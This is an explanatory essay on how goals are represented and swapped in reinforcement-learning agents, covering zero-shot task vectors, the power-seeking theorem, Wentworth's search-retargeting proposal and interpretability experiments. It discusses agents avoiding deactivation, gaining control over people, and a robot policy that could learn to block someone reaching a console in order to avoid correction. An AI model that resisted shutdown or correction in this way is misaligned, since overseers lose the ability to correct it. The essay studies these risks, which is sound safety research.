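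Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the limit on every goal's failure rate with a limit on the average, which is closer to how people measure real agents. If the agent sees only part of the state, Nayebi's version no longer recovers the transition probabilities, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. Good performance then requires a memory that distinguishes between histories with different likely futures. Nayebi also stresses that the only distinctions goals can force an agent to learn are the ones they test.

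### What this means for zero-shot agents

The theorem does not apply directly to most zero-shot agents. Their rewards depend on the current state, so a task vector can't express "at most three times in ten attempts" unless the state includes a counter.

An exact FB representation contains a world model for a simpler reason. The visit table obeys a Bellman equation, and one can solve that equation for the transition probabilities:

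P = M(I + γMπ)⁻¹

M is the visit table of one policy, and Mπ is that table averaged over the policy's actions. In the three-state loop, we can find where state 1 leads without asking the agent to choose between goals. Subtracting half the row for state 2 from the row for state 1 gives 0, 1, 0, which means that state 1 always leads to state 2.

Compression can destroy this information. The rank-one approximation of the loop has 2/3 in every entry, so the same formula gives a 1/3 probability of moving to each state. A compressed network can still be good at reaching distant regions, because compression keeps the large patterns in the visit table that this requires, but its predictions may be useless for simulating single steps. Successor features that count only apples and berries contain even less of it, since they do not distinguish between two equally long routes to the same fruit.

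How separate an agent's knowledge is from its goals therefore depends on the range of tasks it can handle. An agent that could handle every goal in the theorem would need knowledge of its environment that it could use for any of them, including goals it never trained on. Richens and colleagues see an opportunity for safety, because overseers could extract the agent's model of its environment and use it to check the agent's plans. The same knowledge would also make the agent capable of pursuing goals that nobody should give it.

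### Why most settings keep options open

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, ask what such agents have in common across goals. They call a decision-making procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its parameter setting favours the first set, some rearrangement of that setting makes it favour the second. Swapping the values of two outcomes is one such rearrangement. Their example comes from the game *Pac-Man*. If the agent goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent picks the best one:

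| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

The agent goes right in four of the six cases, because two of the three outcomes are on that side. In each setting that leads to death, swapping the ghost's value with either the cherry's or the apple's makes the agent survive.

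The general theorem uses the same counting argument. Suppose that every setting that leads to death has n rearrangements that lead to survival, and that no two of these rearrangements produce the same setting. Then among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many lead to survival as to death. The agent doesn't have to maximize anything. For example, a six-position dial meets the condition if only the first position leads to death. An agent that always goes left doesn't meet it, because no setting changes its choice.

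Turner and Tadepalli call going right "power-seeking" because it keeps the agent alive and able to reach many outcomes. They argue that for advanced agents in the real world, the same reasoning would favour avoiding deactivation and gaining control over people.

Changing the reward can redirect an agent only if the agent is competent enough. DQN never gets out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of reward can send it to another room. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will stay for the key in the first room if keys give more reward than swords, and leave if swords give more. For this reason, Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable.

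### Do task vectors meet the condition?

In their setting, changing the reward means training a new policy, and they can only speculate about whether the new reward becomes the policy's internal goal. A zero-shot agent removes much of that uncertainty because its goal is the vector a user gives the trained network, and the user can change that vector without retraining.

If FB were exact for every reward, the *Pac-Man* argument would apply unchanged, because swapping the rewards of two outcomes would give another reward with its own task vector. With fewer features, the swapped reward may have no exact vector. Suppose a single feature is −1 for the ghost, 0 for the cherry and 1 for the apple. A positive z leads to the apple and a negative z to the ghost, so half of the directions lead to death instead of a third, and none leads to the cherry. If the ghost and the cherry swap feature values,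 no direction leads to death. The share of vectors that keep options open therefore depends on the features as well as the number of outcomes.

With many independent features, the tendency can be very strong. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off and earn nothing from then on, or go to one of ten places and stay there, where each place has its own feature. Switching off is best only if all ten weights are negative. For a weight vector in a random direction, the probability of this is 1 in 1,024.

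But people don't pick tasks at random. A user can ask the agent to switch off, or can reward it for finishing a job and then stopping, if the features can represent that. The theorem counts settings, so it gives the probability of a dangerous request only if every rearrangement is equally likely.

An agent also has to know about shutdown to avoid it. FB-CPR's humanoid senses only its own body, and I-BFM adds a box to the observations. Neither agent's state includes an operator or an off switch, so neither can learn to avoid being shut down. This safeguard would weaken if designers trained agents on richer data that included people and their controls.

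### A goal that is easy to replace

An agent is easier to correct when its goal is a task vector than when the goal is encoded in a network's weights. An operator can inspect the vector, compare it with the request and replace it between steps, without retraining.

The usual training method also gives π_z no incentive to prevent the replacement. It computes each policy's value as though z will never change, so a change of vector never appears as a loss. The agent may still resist other kinds of correction. Suppose the data showed that the robot stops moving whenever someone reaches a certain console. Letting that person through would then have a lower value, because the robot would miss later visits. The policy could learn to block the way, even though it doesn't represent the possibility of its vector being changed.

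A badly specified goal takes effect as quickly as a well-specified one. An ordinary agent with the wrong reward usually needs a long training run before it can pursue that reward competently, so its designers have time to notice the mistake. A zero-shot agent is already trained. It computes its goal by averaging over some labelled states and can pursue it competently from the first step.

Users therefore have to do most of the checking before the agent moves. Ranking stored states by φ·z takes little computation and would expose many projection errors, such as a vector that ranks a smaller reward above a larger one. It would not expose the problem when the features represent the reward perfectly but the reward omits something the user cares about. If a user rewards a robot for carrying boxes quickly and forgets to account for the people in the corridor, the ranking will still look as the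 user intended.

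## Swapping the goal in networks trained on fixed rewards

A zero-shot agent is designed with a separate input for its goal. Most networks trained by reinforcement learning have no such input. A chess network, for example, learns from a single fixed reward, and its weights contain both knowledge of chess and whatever makes it play to win. The two could still be separate inside the network. If they are, someone who found the component that sets the goal could change it without retraining the network.

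### Wentworth's proposal

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed swapping a trained network's goal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). The proposal assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the network, which takes a target and finds a way to reach it. It also assumes that the network has an internal concept for whatever its designers want it to aim at, such as what the user intends. Researchers would use interpretability tools, which analyse a network's internal activity, to find both, then make the concept the target of the search.

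Retargeting the search would resemble replacing a task vector, except that researchers would first have to find where the network represents its target. Wentworth favors the method mainly because it would remove the inner alignment problem, that a trained system may pursue a different goal from the one its designers trained it on. The designers would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth thinks the method is not robust enough for a superintelligence because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth's later outline of a route to alignment, still ends with retargeting the search.

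*The pointer resolution problem* (2024) cautions that even if a network has concepts for the things people care about, these could be very fuzzy. Zero-shot agents have a related problem when their features can't represent the requested reward.

### Are the heuristics tied to the old goal?

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the systems people care about will contain a retargetable search. Shah considers the idea a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments. Search is also inefficient. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, so most of its skill would lie in the heuristics that generate them. If those heuristics suit only the old goal, changing the target does little good because they may not generate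 any plans that reach the new one. Generalized policy improvement failed in the same way when all the stored policies had learned to stand still.

Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal. A*, a common search method, extends the route with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. In a maze, the straight-line distance, ignoring walls, can serve as the estimate of steps remaining. The same heuristic works for any destination.

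Another commenter gave the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. It combines search with heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. If the goal were to have as many pawns as possible, the search could still run, but those heuristics would no longer help, and someone would have to develop new ones. Someone replied that programs this specialized are not the general systems that pose most of the risk.

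Wentworth also argued that people must have a retargetable search, since they can take on tasks as different as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and setting moderation policies for a website. Shah disagreed, and did not expect that anyone could easily retarget an adult's brain, even if they could read and edit it.

Wentworth and Shah disagreed partly because they had different kinds of system in mind. Wentworth was describing a system that uses a general search routine on one subproblem after another, and he would change only the target of the outermost search. Shah accepted that a trained system could work like this, but still expected real systems to depend mostly on skills specific to their training.

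Editing the network tests Wentworth's and Shah's views better than looking for search inside it. Finding something that looks like search would not settle the matter, partly because, as *Searching for Search* (2022) argues, nobody has a clear definition of search. If Wentworth is right, changing the target in one place should send the network to many destinations, including some it never trained to reach, and it should still plan well over many steps. If Shah is right, the network should become less competent after the edit, or each new goal should require its own changes. A change in the next action alone is compatible with both views.

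### Moving the cheese in a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to change the goal of a trained network with 3.5 million parameters by editing it. The network had trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner.

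In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged, three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for path length. This suggests that the network has at least two goals, and that seeing cheese nearby makes it more likely to pursue the cheese.

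The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. The researchers found 11 channels that are active near the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. At the point where the paths diverge, the network's most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

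They could also redirect the network by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The network then often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured the effect with the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gives to each step of the direct path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. With a score of 0.647, the network has only a 1.3% chance of staying on a ten-step direct path throughout, although it can leave the path and still reach the target.

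Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The edits also worked less well for targets far from the path to the top-right corner. This fits Shah's view that skills remain tied to the training goal, although the network did reach some places without cheese.

However, the edits may have changed where the network registers the cheese rather than its goal. On the fruit map, this would be like moving the apple instead of changing its weight. Another of the paper's experiments supports this interpretation. The researchers took the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the network less likely to go to the cheese, often as though the cheese were not there. Adding it did not make the network more likely to go there, although it should have if the difference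 worked like a reward weight.

### A network that plans

The maze experiments don't show whether the network plans its route. Sokoban provides better evidence of planning. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto target squares, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned to play without being given a world model. For each square, they used probes to predict from the network's activity which way the agent would next enter it and which way it would next push a box off it. Together these predictions formed a plan, which usually improved when the network had extra time before moving.

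The researchers then edited the plans in levels that had both a short and a long solution. They added activity that meant "never" to squares on the short route, and activity for the desired direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent for edits at each of the network's three layers, compared with edits that used random vectors of similar size.

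| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer walk for the agent | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Same, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Longer route for a box | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Same, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The network therefore acts on its plans. But the goal stayed the same, since the agent still pushed every box onto a target.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a similar network builds its plans. Certain channels mark the squares where a box should move in a given direction. The network's weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. If a path hits a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and removes it. The weights contain part of a world model, because they represent how each move changes a position.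 Multiplying them by 1.4 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. This supports Wentworth's assumption that ordinary training can produce search. It is weaker evidence that the search is general-purpose, because this network searches by connecting boxes to targets. Marking other squares as targets might redirect the search, but there would be nothing to connect if the goal were, for example, to keep the boxes apart.

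Part of the network's preference is also built into the search itself. The training reward included a penalty of 0.1 per step, which favours short routes, but the path channels do not record route length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first. There is no stored penalty to reverse, so making the network prefer long routes would require interfering with the planning process, as the researchers did to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

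### Transplanting goals in Craftax

In *Searching for Goals* (2025), Thomas Bush tested Wentworth's idea more directly in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by *Minecraft* that has many possible goals. The agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Bush trained a network with about 5 million parameters for a billion steps and tried two ways of changing its goal.

The first approach was to look for the current goal in the network's activity. Probes of this activity predicted likely subgoals accurately, but so did probes given only the network's input. In Craftax, the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the next step obvious. The probes therefore gave no evidence that the network stored an explicit goal, though they can't rule it out. Adding the probes' vectors to the network's activity also did not make the network pursue other goals.

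The second method changed the weights. Bush trained copies of the network for another 50 million steps with different rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, and penalized large changes to the weights. Bush then copied the weights that had changed most into the original network. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original network to do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy.

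Changing the goal can mean altering only 0.01% to 1% of the weights. But finding those weights took further training with the new reward, equal to 5% of the original training, whereas a zero-shot agent needs no further training. The tested rewards were also for things that were already useful in the original game, so the experiment does not show that one could give the network an arbitrary new goal.

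Bush concludes that the agent's reflexes can be at least partly retargeted, but that it has no retargetable long-term reasoning. Training on a reward for coal, for instance, might just strengthen existing habits of gathering coal. Each goal seemed to have its own weights, with no shared component that could hold any target. This is closer to what Shah expected. Still, Bush calls the weight-transplant results inconclusive on whether the network contains goal information that could be used to control it.

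### Old goals after new training

Further training is the usual way to change a network's goal, but it may not remove the old one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents learned to reach one object each, such as a red cross. The other 96 learned to reach one object and then trained on a second goal. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

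The researchers then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes that no agent had trained on, with 100 mazes per pair. The training reward did not specify how to choose between two objects, so the choices could have been erratic.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the difference between two scores to predict how likely the agent was to choose one object over the other. A difference of 1, for example, means a 73% chance of choosing the object with the higher score. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

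Shape generally influenced agents' choices more than colour did. Agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after training on the second, even if the second goal lacked them. If the goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young proposed a model in which an object's value is a weighted sum of its features, much like the rewards φ·w that successor features assume. Training on a goal raises the weights of its features until the goal reaches a fixed value. Suppose that value is 2, all weights start at zero and all features are equally easy to learn. The model then gives these weights:

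| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, the red ring starts the second stage with a value of 1 because it is red. Training adds only 1 more, split between the weights for "red" and "ring", and leaves the weight for "cross" unchanged. The red cross is then worth 2.5 and the red ring only 2, so the agent prefers its old goal to its new one.

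In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect another. The researchers fitted it to 298 agents, including 190 more that had trained with various distracting objects in the maze. Fitted only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

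The result shows that retraining is a less reliable way to replace a goal than changing a task vector, at least for this kind of network. It does not show that the network stores its goals separately from its knowledge. The model describes an agent's goals with ten numbers, while the network has 4.8 million parameters, but those ten numbers summarize the agent's choices, and Brown and Young did not look for them inside the network or try to edit them. The experiments used one network design and one training algorithm, with a single training run for most combinations of goals.

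### The comparison with language models

Language models resemble zero-shot agents in some ways. They first learn to predict text without a reward. Developers then train them towards objectives such as solving problems or following instructions, and users specify each task in a prompt.

A language model's prompt is only analogous to a task vector. Training ties each task vector z to the reward φ·z, but learning to predict text doesn't give a prompt such a definite meaning. A prompt also usually mixes the goal with facts about the situation, so there is no separate goal vector to inspect or replace.

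*EVOKE* (2026), which presents a training method for agents, explains why relevant knowledge may not be enough. If training always pairs a situation with the same goal, an agent can learn which action usually comes next without considering its effects. EVOKE therefore keeps the situation fixed and changes the goal, so the agent has to take the goal into account to choose correctly. For example, at an online checkout, the agent should place the order if the goal is to buy now, but return to the cart if the goal is to revise the selection.

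*SteerSearch* (2026) describes this kind of failure in models that search for information to answer questions. An earlier model, Search-R1, was trained with one fixed question per search. In an example where the user changed the question partway through, it found relevant evidence but stayed focused on the original question. SteerSearch trains a model on searches in which the question changes at unpredictable times. In the same example, that model kept the evidence it had collected and answered the new question. This suggests that a model's ability to switch goals depends partly on whether its training included such switches. But the paper concerns goals stated in text and does not show how the model represents them.

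Experiments on internal activity have not yet found a clearly separate goal. Arghal and colleagues, who found a rough map of the maze inside GPT-OSS-20B, also copied activity between runs that differed in where the goal or the agent was. Copying the activity at all layers always changed the model's next action, but it replaces so much of the model's computation that the result can't show whether the goal is separate from the map.

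An edit can also change a model's actions without giving it a new goal. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions, tested this by replacing a robot policy's internal representation of the near future with one associated with a different target. The joint commands changed by about 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees), but the commanded position shifted towards the new target, relative to the old one, by an average of only 0.56 millimetres (95% interval −0.02 to 1.30). The actions depended on the representation, but the test did not show that replacing it transferred the goal.

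Bush suggests that retargeting might be easier in agents based on language models, because pretraining on huge amounts of text may already have taught them about any goal someone would want to give them. That would support Wentworth's assumption about concepts, but it would not guarantee that the model has a search process that can target any of those concepts.
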